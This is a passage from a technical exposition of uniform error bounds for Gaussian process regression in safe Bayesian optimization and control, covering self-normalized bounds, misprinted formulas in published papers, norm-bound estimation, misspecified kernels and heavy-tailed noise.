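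The split still holds under such choices, because the limit on its limited-data part is algebraic and holds for any inputs. The noise part is the difficulty, because when the inputs depend on earlier errors, the weights h(x) do too, and h(x)ᵀε is no longer a sum with fixed weights. The proof of the limit on Z avoids this problem by using a betting argument.

1. Take any function w and multiply together the factors exp(εᵢw(xᵢ)/R − w(xᵢ)²/2), one for each measurement. When the algorithm has chosen xᵢ, the value w(xᵢ) is a known number and the error εᵢ has not yet occurred. The sub-Gaussian condition therefore limits the expected value of each factor to at most 1, whatever rule chose the input.
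2. The running product behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that is never favourable.
3. Average the product over functions w drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k/λ. The result still behaves like such a capital, and the Gaussian integral has the closed form det(I + K/λ)^(−1/2) · exp(Z²/(2R²)).
4. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in such a game ever reaches a capital of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averaged product therefore stays below 1/δ for all n. Taking logarithms gives the limit on Z².

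Step 3 uses the Gaussian process only for averaging, so neither f nor the errors have to be Gaussian. Because Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence, an engineer can also stop collecting data at any time, such as when the bound looks tight enough, without losing the guarantee.

The result is a self-normalized inequality, which compares a random sum with a quantity that grows with the sequence itself. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023), which analyzes the search algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, calls such inequalities an integral tool for building confidence bounds in algorithms like it.

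### From the first theorem to a computable formula

Srinivas and colleagues supplied the earliest bound of this type, for errors that never exceed a known size. In their setting λ is the square of that size. After n measurements the multiplier is

√(2B² + 300 γₙ₊₁ ln³((n + 1)/δ)).

Here γₙ is the maximum information gain, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of n inputs in the domain. If the error in the one-measurement example never exceeds 1, the formula gives a half-width of 64 for a value already known to lie between −3 and 3. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the bound "quite loose" and proves a self-normalized alternative that allows sub-Gaussian errors and a λ different from the noise variance.

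Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the large constant and the cubed logarithm. Their multiplier is

B + R √(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

for λ of at least 1, with a mild extra condition on the kernel when λ equals 1. In the example it gives a half-width of 4.21. They generalized an inequality by Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors for linear models with finitely many features. Chowdhury and Gopalan explain that the earlier argument does not carry over directly, because its limit grows explicitly with the number of features, which is infinite for many kernels. The determinant of an n × n kernel matrix avoids this, since its size depends on the number of measurements.

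In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues used the determinant computed from the actual data instead of its maximum over all possible inputs. They reasoned that a controller needs its error bound only after learning is finished, when the data are known. The bound's width therefore can't be known in advance, but a certificate does not require that.

In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues pointed out that a theorem and a remark in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis together yield the log-determinant formula. This formula is tighter than the 2017 bound, which most analyses of safe search algorithms nevertheless used. Fiedler and colleagues believe that nobody had written the formula out in this form before, and note that other researchers later rediscovered the result.

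### Two misprints

Anyone who programs the bound should know that both papers by Fiedler and colleagues contain a version of the formula that differs from the one derived above. The theorem in the 2021 paper prints

β = B + R √(ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ)), with λ̄ = max{1, λ}.

The printed formula for the multiplier β omits the factor 1/√λ, which appears in the paper's proof. The kernel has the squared unit of f, so the norm of f has no unit and β must have none either. R has the unit of the measurements, and dividing it by √λ removes that unit. With the printed formula, switching from metres to millimetres would change β.

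The missing factor makes the bound too narrow when λ is small. For one input with k(x, x) = 1, Gaussian errors with R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the printed formula gives β = 1.26, while the correct formula gives β = 4.26. With the printed value, the interval has 79% coverage for f = 1 instead of at least 95%. The one-measurement example does not expose the mistake because it uses λ = 1, where the two formulas agree. The proof also wrongly replaces λ by λ̄ in an inequality that points the other way when λ is below 1.

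The 2024 paper restores the factor. Its corrected version of the 2021 bound equals the log-determinant formula for λ below 1 and has an extra n ln λ under the square root for λ above 1. Fiedler and colleagues expect a noticeable difference only when λ is far above 1, but the extra term is about 69 for λ = 2 and n = 100 measurements.

When the same paper states the bound from the thesis, it has 2 ln det(I + K/λ) under the root, but the lines that follow have ln det(I + K/λ). The smaller term is correct, by the betting argument. The extra factor of 2 can only widen the bound, so it does not reduce coverage. The noise term grows by at most a factor of √2, and in the example the half-width rises from 3.95 to 4.04.

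### Why engineers found the bounds too wide

These theorems come from research on search algorithms, where a bound is judged by the regret it implies, which is the total reward lost by not always measuring at the maximum of f. The main question was how fast regret grows with the number of measurements. A constant factor in β doesn't change that rate, so there was little reason to remove a factor of 300. Even the step from Srinivas to Chowdhury and Gopalan improved the regret bounds only by logarithmic factors, according to *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*. But that step shrinks the example's half-width from 64 to 4.21, which determines whether a controller has any feasible action left.

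The information gain was a further obstacle because a regret analysis is done before the search starts and so needs the worst case, γₙ. Finding the inputs that attain γₙ is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Srinivas and colleagues show that always measuring where σ is largest achieves at least 63% of the maximum, so dividing the gain of such a run by 0.63 gives an upper limit that is at most 1.58 times γₙ. Growth rates have been published for common kernels, but as Fiedler and colleagues observe, a controller needs a number for its actual sample size, and a growth rate without constants does not provide one.

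Engineers responded by choosing β themselves, often as a constant. In the bounds for fixed functions, β grows with the amount of data, so their guarantee for all sample sizes does not carry over to a constant β. Fiedler and colleagues note that no one has a principled way to derive such a constant from properties of the machine, whereas B, R and δ each have a definite meaning. As of 2024, they knew of no implementation of SafeOpt, a widely used safe search algorithm, that used a multiplier from theory. They warned that the older bounds can prevent exploration completely.

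The data-dependent version helps more when the measurements are concentrated at a few inputs. Suppose the domain has 100 inputs too far apart to be correlated, with k(x, x) = λ = R = 1, B = 3, δ = 0.05, and errors that never exceed 1. After 100 measurements, the formula of Srinivas and colleagues gives a multiplier of about 2,100 and that of Chowdhury and Gopalan gives 11.8, wherever the measurements were taken. The log-determinant formula gives 6.3 if all 100 were taken at the same input and 11.7 if one was taken at each. For well-spread data, the actual determinant is therefore hardly smaller than the worst case, and its main advantage is that the user can compute it directly from the kernel matrix.

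### What still makes the bound wide

Even the log-determinant formula can give a wider interval than the norm bound gives without any data. In the one-measurement example, B = 3 already guarantees that f lies between −3 and 3, whereas the formula gives y/2 ± 3.95, and its half-width stays above 3 for every positive λ. A user can always intersect the interval with |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x), which holds with certainty if B is correct, so the intersection does not increase the failure probability.

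Much of the excess comes from multiplying B by σ(x) instead of by the smaller limited-data part. The table shows the example as measurements accumulate at the single input. The split column assumes Gaussian errors and a sample size chosen in advance.

| Measurements | Limited-data part | Noise part | Split bound | Log-determinant bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 2.48 | 3.95 |
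| 10 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The log-determinant formula adds 2.45 for noise even when there are no data, and so no noise to allow for. After 100 measurements, it still adds Bσ = 0.30 for the limited-data part, which has almost vanished.

The second excess is easy to remove. The limited-data part needs no probability argument, so it can be combined with the limit on Z:

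|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B √(σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖²) + (R/√λ) σ(x) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Like the log-determinant formula, this bound holds for all inputs and sample sizes, even when inputs depend on earlier measurements. Its half-width is 3.33 after one measurement and 0.35 after 100, compared with 3.95 and 0.62 for the log-determinant formula.

Removing the excess in the noise part takes more. Far from the data h(x) is nearly zero, so noise hardly affects μ(x), but the Cauchy–Schwarz step leaves a noise term proportional to σ(x), which is largest there. For independent errors and inputs fixed in advance, Fiedler and colleagues offer an alternative that limits the total size of the error vector:

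|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ(x) + R‖h(x)‖ √(n + 2√(n ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The noise term now vanishes far from the data, and the bound doesn't require a determinant. But the last factor grows like √n, because the bound allows for the whole error vector pointing in the worst direction at every x. In the example, the half-width is 3.74 after one measurement and 1.47 after 100, compared with 3.95 and 0.62 from the log-determinant formula.

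Teutsch and colleagues avoid the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the noise part by applying the grid argument of Lederer and colleagues to h(x)ᵀε. This brings back a multiplier that depends on the grid, but it applies only to R‖h(x)‖, not to B. The multiplier is about 8.6, including the allowance for all sample sizes, after 100 evenly spaced measurements on an interval of length 10, with their kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.001, and a grid fine enough to keep the correction at 0.001. In the same setting, the corresponding factor in the log-determinant formula is about 10, and it multiplies the larger quantity σ(x).

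Teutsch and colleagues compared total widths by drawing up to 1,000 inputs uniformly from a domain with sides of length 10 and integrating each error bound over the domain. They used B = 5, one to three input dimensions and bounded noise of several sizes, and repeated each setting 100 times. Their bound was narrower than the log-determinant formula in every scenario, and the advantage grew with the number of dimensions, as unexplored space made up more of the domain. The √n bound was up to 7.5% narrower than theirs with little data, but quickly lost this advantage as data accumulated.

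The narrower bound has a more restricted guarantee, however, because Teutsch and colleagues treat the inputs as deterministic. They state in a footnote that the self-normalized bounds differ in this respect. Inputs drawn at random, independently of the errors, as in their comparison of widths, meet this condition once we fix their values, so an engineer who plans the experiment in advance can use the narrower bound. Data from a safe search or from a controller's own trajectory do not meet it, because the inputs depend on earlier errors, although the paper names safe search as a setting where validity for all sample sizes is especially interesting. For such data, the combination of the limited-data part with the log-determinant noise term remains valid.

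## Theory: wrong kernels, wrong norm bounds and fitted hyperparameters

The bounds for a fixed function hold only if its norm under the chosen kernel is at most B. In the one-measurement example, suppose the engineer assumes B = 1 but the true value is f = 3. The split bound with Gaussian errors then has a half-width of 0.50 + 0.98 = 1.48 instead of 2.48, and its coverage falls from 97.5% to 48%. More measurements at the same input restore most of the lost coverage, because they shrink the limited-data part, the only part that contains B. Coverage at f = 3 rises to 91% after ten measurements and 95% after a hundred, but it stays low where data are sparse.

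With the log-determinant formula, the same mistake lowers coverage noticeably only when B is further off. For B = 1, the half-width after one measurement is 2.54, and the slack in the noise term keeps coverage at 98% for f = 3, but coverage drops to 53% for f = 5. A simulation with a moderately wrong B can therefore show no failures even though the theorem no longer applies.

### What finite data reveal about the norm

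No rule can compute a reliable B from finite data alone. For example, under a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1, a function g that equals 0 at two inputs one length scale apart and 1 halfway between them has a norm of at least 5.7. If f is measured only at those two inputs, adding a multiple of g to f leaves the measured values and the distribution of the measurements unchanged, but the norm of the sum grows without limit as the multiple grows. So for any finite B the rule produces, some function that fits the data equally well has a larger norm. The same construction works for any finite set of inputs that leaves a gap.

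The smallest norm of any function that passes through a set of exact function values is a lower limit on the true function's norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed formulas for the RKHS norm in 2024 and found that the numerical methods based on finitely many inputs generally give only such lower limits and need noise-free values. With noisy values, even the lower limit can be wrong. A function that passes through two measurements a tenth of a length scale apart that differ by 0.1 must have a norm of at least 1, but the difference may be entirely measurement error.

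Prior knowledge from physics gives limited help in choosing the norm bound B. For a squared-exponential kernel, the squared norm is a sum over the frequencies in f, with frequency ω weighted in proportion to exp(ℓ²ω²/2). A component with ω = 5/ℓ, which repeats every 1.3 length scales, counts about 268,000 times as much as a very slow component of equal energy. An engineer may know the largest force and the steepest slope of a friction curve and still have no limit on such a component. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no realistic case in which anyone had turned engineering knowledge into a number for B. They add that choosing a deliberately large B does not solve the problem, because nobody can say which value would be large enough, and a value that is far too large stops a safe search from exploring.

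### Estimating the norm with random functions

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, proposed estimating the norm bound B during the search. They start from the norm of the posterior mean, which the user can compute. In their experiments, this norm approached the norm of f from below as the data filled the domain.

1. A neural network predicts the norm of f from the norm of the posterior mean and from a measure of how densely the data cover the domain. Its training data come from artificial functions with known norms.
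2. The algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. Each is a sum of, for example, 100 kernel functions. The data determine some of the coefficients, and the algorithm draws the others uniformly from an interval [−c, c].
3. It averages the norms of these random functions and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent variables can stray from its expected value. If the network's prediction lies below this threshold, the algorithm generates more functions and eventually multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

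If the norm of f does not exceed the expected norm of the random functions, the theorem guarantees that B is at least the norm of f with probability 1 − δ. This probability is only over the computer's random draws. Drawing more functions can make both δ and the margin arbitrarily small without any new measurements, so a small δ is not evidence about f.

In three examples with a true norm of 1, the threshold was 5.71 with 5 samples, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The first value is large mostly because of the chosen coefficient range and number of terms. Before any data arrive, a sum of 100 kernel functions with coefficients between −c and c has a root-mean-square norm of √(100/3) = 5.8 for c = 1, but only 0.23 for c = 0.04. Tokmak and colleagues tried c = 0.04 on a function with norm 2, and the search stayed safe because the network still predicted a reasonable norm. The theorem's assumption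 is doubtful here, and they acknowledge that it can fail if the true norm is large, the samples are few and c is too small. Choosing c and the number of terms therefore partly replaces choosing B.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replace the average with a high quantile. They assume that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. With 1,000 random functions, an allowed failure probability of 10% and a confidence of 99%, the method can discard roughly the 78 largest norms and use the next largest as B. A neural network's prediction sets an additional lower limit on B. If the error bound may fail with probability 1%, the combined nominal level is 0.90 × 0.99, or 89%.

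They tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for two of them, far fewer than the 20 failures the setting allows. But the test functions were random kernel sums, like the functions from which the method computes its estimate, so the test nearly satisfied the assumption by design. Fiedler and colleagues had shown in 2021 how much the way test functions are generated matters. Functions they built from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS seemed to turn more sharply than random kernel sums with the same norm.

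As printed, the 2025 algorithm starts from an infinite bound and never lowers it, so the comparison in the update line is presumably the wrong way round. If it is reversed, the bound can only fall, so later data cannot correct an early underestimate.

Before either method appeared, Fiedler and colleagues objected that every measurement in a safe search must already be safe, so an algorithm cannot first collect the data it needs to estimate the constant that keeps measurements safe. They were writing about estimating a slope limit, but the objection applies equally to a norm. The most important region also stays unmeasured. Tokmak and colleagues expect the largest norms where a controller becomes unstable, because a tiny change in a parameter there changes the outcome drastically. Both of their algorithms therefore estimate separate norms for smaller regions around the data, which makes the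 search less cautious but requires a correct estimate for each region.

The 2025 paper concedes the main point, that generating random functions imposes a prior on f and so leads back to the Bayesian setting. It responds that guessing B also imposes prior knowledge, which is fair, but even a correct distribution of norms gives coverage only on average over functions. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, repeated that no one can yet reliably derive B from established engineering knowledge. The estimates are better guesses than a constant picked by hand, but they do not certify the safety of an individual machine.

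### A length scale that is too short

With a squared-exponential kernel, shortening the length scale never makes σ smaller. The reason is algebraic.

1. The kernel with the shorter length scale equals the one with the longer length scale times a third squared-exponential kernel, whose value at distance zero is 1.
2. Write down the covariance matrix of f(x) and all measurements under the longer length scale. The posterior variance σ²(x) is the largest number one can subtract from the diagonal entry for f(x) while the matrix remains positive semidefinite, meaning that it assigns no combination of the variables a negative variance.
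3. Multiply this reduced matrix, entry by entry, by the matrix of the third kernel. The result is again positive semidefinite, by Schur's product theorem, and the diagonal has not changed. The same number can therefore be subtracted under the shorter length scale, whose σ²(x) must be at least as large.

For example, at a distance of 0.2 from a single exact measurement, σ is 0.80 with a length scale of 0.2 and 0.38 with a length scale of 0.5.

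Every function in the RKHS for a longer length scale also belongs to the RKHS for a shorter one. From this, Fiedler and colleagues concluded in 2021 that their bound holds unchanged if the engineer underestimates the length scale of a squared-exponential kernel. Their argument also requires, as they state, that f's norm does not increase when f moves from the first RKHS to the second.

This condition fails. For the norm never to increase, the assumed kernel minus the true kernel must be positive semidefinite. Both kernels equal 1 at distance zero, so their difference has a zero diagonal, and a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero diagonal is zero everywhere. Therefore, whenever the two length scales differ, some function has a larger norm under the shorter one.

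The affected functions are those that vary slowly. An example is two inputs 0.5 apart, with a true length scale of 0.5 and an assumed length scale of 0.2.

| Values at the two inputs | Smallest norm, length scale 0.5 | Smallest norm, length scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| +1 and +1 | 1.12 | 1.38 |

The shorter length scale makes rapid change cheaper, but it makes a wide plateau more expensive, because the plateau now has to consist of several narrow bumps. Comparing the frequency weights of the two kernels gives the worst case. In d dimensions the norm can grow by a factor of up to

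(true length scale / assumed length scale)^(d/2).

For 0.5 and 0.2 in one dimension, the factor is 1.58, so a norm bound of 2 must increase to about 3.2. The factor is 15.6 in six dimensions and 98 in ten.

A larger norm can make the bound fail, though it does not always do so. Suppose the input has ten dimensions, the assumed length scale is 0.2, and f is measured exactly at 20 inputs, two on each axis, all 0.31 from the origin. Let f be a single kernel function centred at the origin with the true length scale of 0.5. Its true norm and its value at the origin are both 1, and every measurement equals 0.82. The posterior mean at the origin is 1.88, because under the short length scale the 20 measurements count as nearly independent evidence that f is high there, and their contributions add up. The error is 0.88 and σ is 0.56, so a bound of Bσ with B = 1 always misses f at the origin. Underestimating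 the length scale is still the safer mistake, provided that B grows as the assumed length scale shrinks.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause built a search algorithm on this idea in 2019. It gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound, so that the set of allowed functions eventually includes f. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the method has no safety guarantee and gives the user no way to tell when the set has become large enough.

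### A length scale that is too long

If the assumed length scale of a squared-exponential kernel is longer than the true one, no increase in B is enough in general. The weights in the assumed kernel's norm grow so fast with frequency that many functions from the true RKHS have infinite norm. For example, a Gaussian bump of width 0.2 has norm 1 under a length scale of 0.2 and infinite norm under a length scale of 0.5.

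Matérn kernels are more forgiving, because their frequency weights grow only like a power of ω. For two Matérn kernels with the same smoothness parameter ν, a length scale that is too long increases the norm by at most

(assumed length scale / true length scale)^ν.

Tokmak and colleagues use the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 in their experiments. If the length scale of this kernel is 2.5 times too long, the norm grows by a factor of at most 4.0 in any number of dimensions. An engineer who is unsure about the length scale can allow for this growth when choosing the norm bound.

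### Functions outside the RKHS

A theorem in the 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues covers functions in the RKHS of a kernel other than the assumed one. It assumes that f has norm at most B under the true kernel, and that the two kernels never differ by more than a known amount η. The proof bounds the error that the true kernel would give and then replaces every quantity the user cannot compute, which leads to three corrections.

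- The noise variance in the log-determinant rises from λ to λ + nη, because the eigenvalues of the two kernel matrices differ by at most nη.
- The posterior standard deviation rises from σ(x) to √(σ²(x) + S²(x)), where S² limits the difference between the two posterior variances.
- The bound gains an offset C(x)‖y‖, which limits the difference between the two posterior means. The width therefore depends on the measured values.

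The corrections keep the band's width positive even where σ(x) is zero. This is necessary because f may lie outside the assumed RKHS, which always contains μ.

However, the corrections do not vanish when the two kernels agree. The proof limits the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their sizes, so C(x) stays large even for η = 0. In the one-measurement example with B = 3, y = 3 and the correct kernel, the half-width grows from 3.95 to 12.4 for no reason. A standard identity for the difference of two inverses gives a limit proportional to η:

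‖(K̃ + λI)⁻¹ − (K + λI)⁻¹‖ ≤ (nη/λ) ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖,

where K̃ is the matrix for the true kernel. With η = 0.01, this reduces C in the example from 1.52 to 0.01.

The identity helps only when the kernels are close. Squared-exponential kernels with length scales of 0.2 and 0.5 differ by up to 0.59, so with 50 measurements nη is about 30. In a simulation with these length scales and functions of norm 2, Fiedler and colleagues obtained bounds with an average width of about 95. Such functions never exceed 2 in absolute value, so the theorem's assumption that B = 2 already gives a far better bound. The nominal bound was narrower but failed too often for some of the functions.

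A second approach starts from an approximation error. Suppose that some function f* in the assumed RKHS has norm at most B and differs from f by at most α everywhere. The measurements then contain the values of f*, the measurement errors and an extra error of at most α each. The extra errors shift the posterior mean by at most α√n‖h(x)‖, where h(x) holds the weights of the measurements. Since ‖h(x)‖ is at most σ(x)/√λ, this gives

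|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ α + (β + α√(n/λ)) σ(x).

Bogunovic and Krause used this larger multiplier in 2021 for search algorithms with a known approximation error. It doesn't increase the bound's failure probability, because it holds for any extra errors within the limit. Replacing the √n term with α times the sum of the absolute weights gives a narrower bound with little extra computation.

A one-feature example shows why the multiplier must grow. Let the model be f(x) = wx with a standard Gaussian prior on w and λ = 0.01, and let the true values be 1 at x = 1 and 1.5 at x = 2. No line through the origin passes through both points. With half of the measurements at each input, the fitted slope settles at 0.8, so the error at x = 1 stays at about 0.2 as measurements are added. Meanwhile, σ(1) falls from 0.02 after 10 measurements to 0.002 after 1,000. The error therefore grows from 10 to 100 posterior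 standard deviations, and the coverage of any bound with a fixed multiplier goes to zero. The best line misses both true values by α = 0.17, and the two terms that contain α add up to 0.27 for both sample sizes, which exceeds the error of 0.2.

A squared-exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval to any accuracy, though the approximation may need a huge norm. It cannot do this for a function with a jump, because any continuous function misses a jump of size J by at least J/2 on one side. For dry friction that jumps by 1 newton, α is therefore at least 0.5 newtons. An engineer can measure J in this case, but for most functions α is as hard to obtain as B. The two also depend on each other, since allowing a larger norm permits a smaller approximation error.

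### Kernel parameters chosen by likelihood

So far the kernel has been wrong but fixed. If the engineer fits its parameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the kernel depends on the same measurement errors that enter μ. In the betting argument, the gambler averages over functions drawn with a kernel chosen before the errors occur. If the kernel is chosen afterwards, the limit on the gambler's winnings no longer holds. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their theorems do not directly apply to fitted kernels.

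In the one-measurement example with f = 0.5, fitting the prior variance s² by maximum likelihood reduces the coverage of the 95% interval to about 33%, compared with 98.8% when s² is fixed at 1. The noise variance stays at 1, so the measurement y has variance s² + 1 under the model. The likelihood is therefore largest at s² = y² − 1, or at s² = 0 if y lies between −1 and 1. In the second case, which occurs in 62% of repetitions, the fitted model puts all its probability on f = 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. When f is drawn from the correct prior instead, the interval still collapses in 52% of repetitions. With ten measurements at inputs so far apart that the function values are uncorrelated, the fitted s² is zero in 11% of data sets.

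A union bound solves part of this problem. If the engineer lists M candidate kernels before seeing the data and divides δ equally among them, the log-determinant bound holds for all of them simultaneously, including whichever one maximizes the likelihood. The term 2 ln(1/δ) becomes 2 ln(M/δ), which for 1,000 candidates adds only 13.8 under the square root. But the engineer also needs a correct norm bound for every kernel that might maximize the likelihood. If the maximum is at s² = 0, the RKHS contains only the zero function, so no B is large enough for f = 0.5.

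### A confidence region for the length scales

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, replace the single fitted value of each length scale with a range. They work in the Bayesian setting and assume that the length scales, one for each input dimension, are drawn from a prior distribution, and that f is then drawn from a Gaussian process with those length scales.

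1. Compute the posterior distribution of the length scales. Choose a lower vector a and an upper vector b such that the true length scales lie between them with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Many choices satisfy this, and Capone and colleagues look for the smallest box.
2. For each fixed vector of length scales, take a uniform bound from the existing theory that fails with probability at most ρ. Let β be the largest multiplier that any vector in the box requires.
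3. Replace the unknown true σ by the one computed with the shortest length scales, σₐ. For a broad class of kernels that includes the squared-exponential and Matérn families, the true σ is at most Γσₐ, where Γ² is the product of the ratios bᵢ/aᵢ over all dimensions.
4. Allow for the difference between the posterior mean that the engineer uses, with any length scales in the box, and the one with the true length scales. Each mean is at most ‖y‖σ/√λ in size, so their difference is at most twice that.

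The result is that, with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ),

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Γ (β + 2‖y‖/√λ) σₐ(x) for all x.

The factor Γ equals the worst-case growth of the norm when the length scale is too short, with a replacing the assumed length scales and b replacing the true ones. For squared-exponential kernels, Capone and colleagues observed in numerical tests that Γ = 1 is enough, and the product argument above proves it.

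The last term in the bracket is a bigger obstacle. With 50 measurements of typical size 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it equals 141. It allows for as much disagreement between the two posterior means as if they were unrelated, although both fit the same data. Capone and colleagues suggest evaluating the means for several length scales and substituting a smaller number if they are close. That is sensible, but checking selected length scales and inputs does not prove that the means are close for all of them.

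In their experiments, they set the squared multiplier to 2 for all methods because the theorem's values for it were very high. If the code follows the printed formula, the bounds extend 1.41 posterior standard deviations to each side. The comparison therefore tests only step 3, the use of σₐ. The table shows the average share of held-out measurements outside the bounds. The fully Bayesian method averages its predictions over the posterior distribution of the kernel parameters.

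| Data set | Training points | Shortest plausible length scales | Maximum likelihood | Fully Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | 50 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | 300 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Wine quality | 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
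| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 5,000 | 2% | 98% | – |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 1% | 97% | – |

A correct Gaussian model would leave 16% of the values outside a band of 1.41 standard deviations, or 5% outside a band of 2. On the Sarcos data, which have 21 input dimensions, the fitted model was overconfident almost everywhere, and using the shortest plausible length scales removed most of the violations. On the house prices it helped much less, and the violation rate with this method nearly doubled as the data grew from 50 to 450 points. A likely explanation is that more data narrow the range of plausible length scales, while house prices are still not a draw from the assumed process. For the two largest Sarcos sets, Capone and colleagues centred the prior for the kernel parameters on the likelihood maximum. This uses the data twice, and their theorem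 does not cover it.

They also simulated a one-joint robot arm with a motor and learned its three unknown functions from 10 data points. The controller's gains rose in proportion to the error bound. In 100 simulations from random starting positions, the gains based on σₐ brought the tracking error below the target of 1. The gains from the other two methods were too low to do this because their uncertainty estimates were too small away from the data.

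Capone and colleagues see no direct counterpart of their method for a fixed function with a norm bound, and count this in favour of the Bayesian view. A counterpart is hard to find because a fixed function has no true length scale. It belongs to the RKHSs of many length scales, with a different norm in each. A distribution over length scales makes sense only if the function is drawn at random.

### Learned features as kernel parameters

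A deep kernel applies an ordinary kernel to the output of a neural network. The network's weights, like those in the layers before a Bayesian last layer, are kernel parameters fitted to data, and there may be millions of them.

With a list of candidate kernels, the bound widens as the number of hyperparameters grows. For one length scale with 1,000 possible values, the extra term under the square root is 13.8. For 10,000 network weights with 1,000 possible values each, it is about 138,000, and its square root alone contributes more than 370 to the multiplier when R = √λ. The method of Capone and colleagues uses a box around the hyperparameters, which would be very hard to compute for so many weights, and their result about shorter length scales does not extend to general network weights.

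Splitting the data avoids this problem. The engineer trains the network on one part of the data, then treats the features as fixed and computes μ, σ and the bound only from the other part. The errors in the second part did not influence the kernel, so the proofs apply again. Splitting also works for fitted length scales, but it leaves fewer measurements for the bound.

It does not ensure that f is a combination of the learned features. If f is not, the error behaves as in the example with the line through the origin. A valid bound must then include an approximation error α for the learned features, and a good fit to the training data does not determine α at other inputs.

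### Large samples and fitted smoothness

Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) examined whether fitted parameters become harmless once there are enough data. They studied an idealized problem in which the data are noisy versions of the coefficients of f in a series expansion, and used the marginal likelihood to select the prior's smoothness parameter. They then studied a ball around the posterior mean that has a prescribed posterior probability, after enlarging the ball by a constant factor.

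Coverage depends on the function. It is high for functions with a "polished tail", which means that the sum of squares of all coefficients beyond any point in the series is at most a constant times the sum of squares of the next block. For such functions, the coefficients that the data can resolve indicate how large the others are. For some functions outside this class, coverage is very poor, even in very large samples. Such a function can have a long run of tiny coefficients followed by larger ones that are still hidden in the noise. The data then look as if they came from a smooth function, so the prior selected by likelihood is smooth and the ball is too small. More data reveal the hidden coefficients, but another run of tiny ones may follow.

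These results concern the average error over the domain, not the error at every input, so they do not directly give a bound for a controller. They show that the polished-tail condition, or a similar assumption about f, is still needed even with large samples.

Neiswanger and Ramdas proposed in 2021 to keep the Gaussian process as a working model without assuming that its prior is correct. Their method computes the ratio of prior density to posterior density for each candidate function and keeps the candidates whose ratio is below 1/δ. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the probability density of the data under the whole model divided by their density under that candidate. For the true function, the ratio behaves like the gambler's capital in the betting argument, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

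In the one-measurement example with δ = 0.05, the method gives the interval

y ± √(6.68 + y²/2).

At y = 3 the half-width is 3.34, compared with 1.39 for the plain posterior interval. The coverage is at least 95% for every f, without any norm bound. A poor prior only makes the interval wider. The prior may average over many length scales, as long as the engineer fixes the average in advance.

However, the ratio depends on f only through its values at the measured inputs. The argument alone rules out no values of f between those inputs, so a controller that visits new states still needs a norm bound, a slope limit or a similar restriction. The game is also fair only if the assumed distribution of the measurement errors is correct.

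## Theory: heavy-tailed, bounded and correlated measurement errors

Suppose the measurement errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional outliers, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. An error then exceeds c in size with probability

(2/π) [arctan(1/c) − c/(1 + c²)].

With these Student-t errors, the bound fails 4.3% of the time at c = 1.96, slightly less than the nominal 5%. At c = 3.29, the Gaussian multiplier for 99.9%, it fails 1.1% of the time instead of 0.1%. A check at the 95% level would therefore miss the problem, even though the bound fails about ten times too often at the level a certificate needs. Compared with Gaussian errors, these errors are more often very small and more often very large, and the two tail probabilities cross at 2.1 standard deviations. Proofs that use a grid need even larger multipliers. Dividing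 a failure probability of 0.1% among 1,000 grid points gives a Gaussian multiplier of 4.89, which the Student-t errors exceed about 3,500 times as often as intended.

### How far averaging helps

The error of μ includes the weighted sum h(x)ᵀε, which is nearly Gaussian when many errors have similar weights. The table shows how often this sum exceeds 1.96 and 3.29 times its standard deviation when the errors are Student-t as above and all weights are equal.

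| Errors in the sum | Beyond 1.96 (Gaussian: 5%) | Beyond 3.29 (Gaussian: 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.12% |

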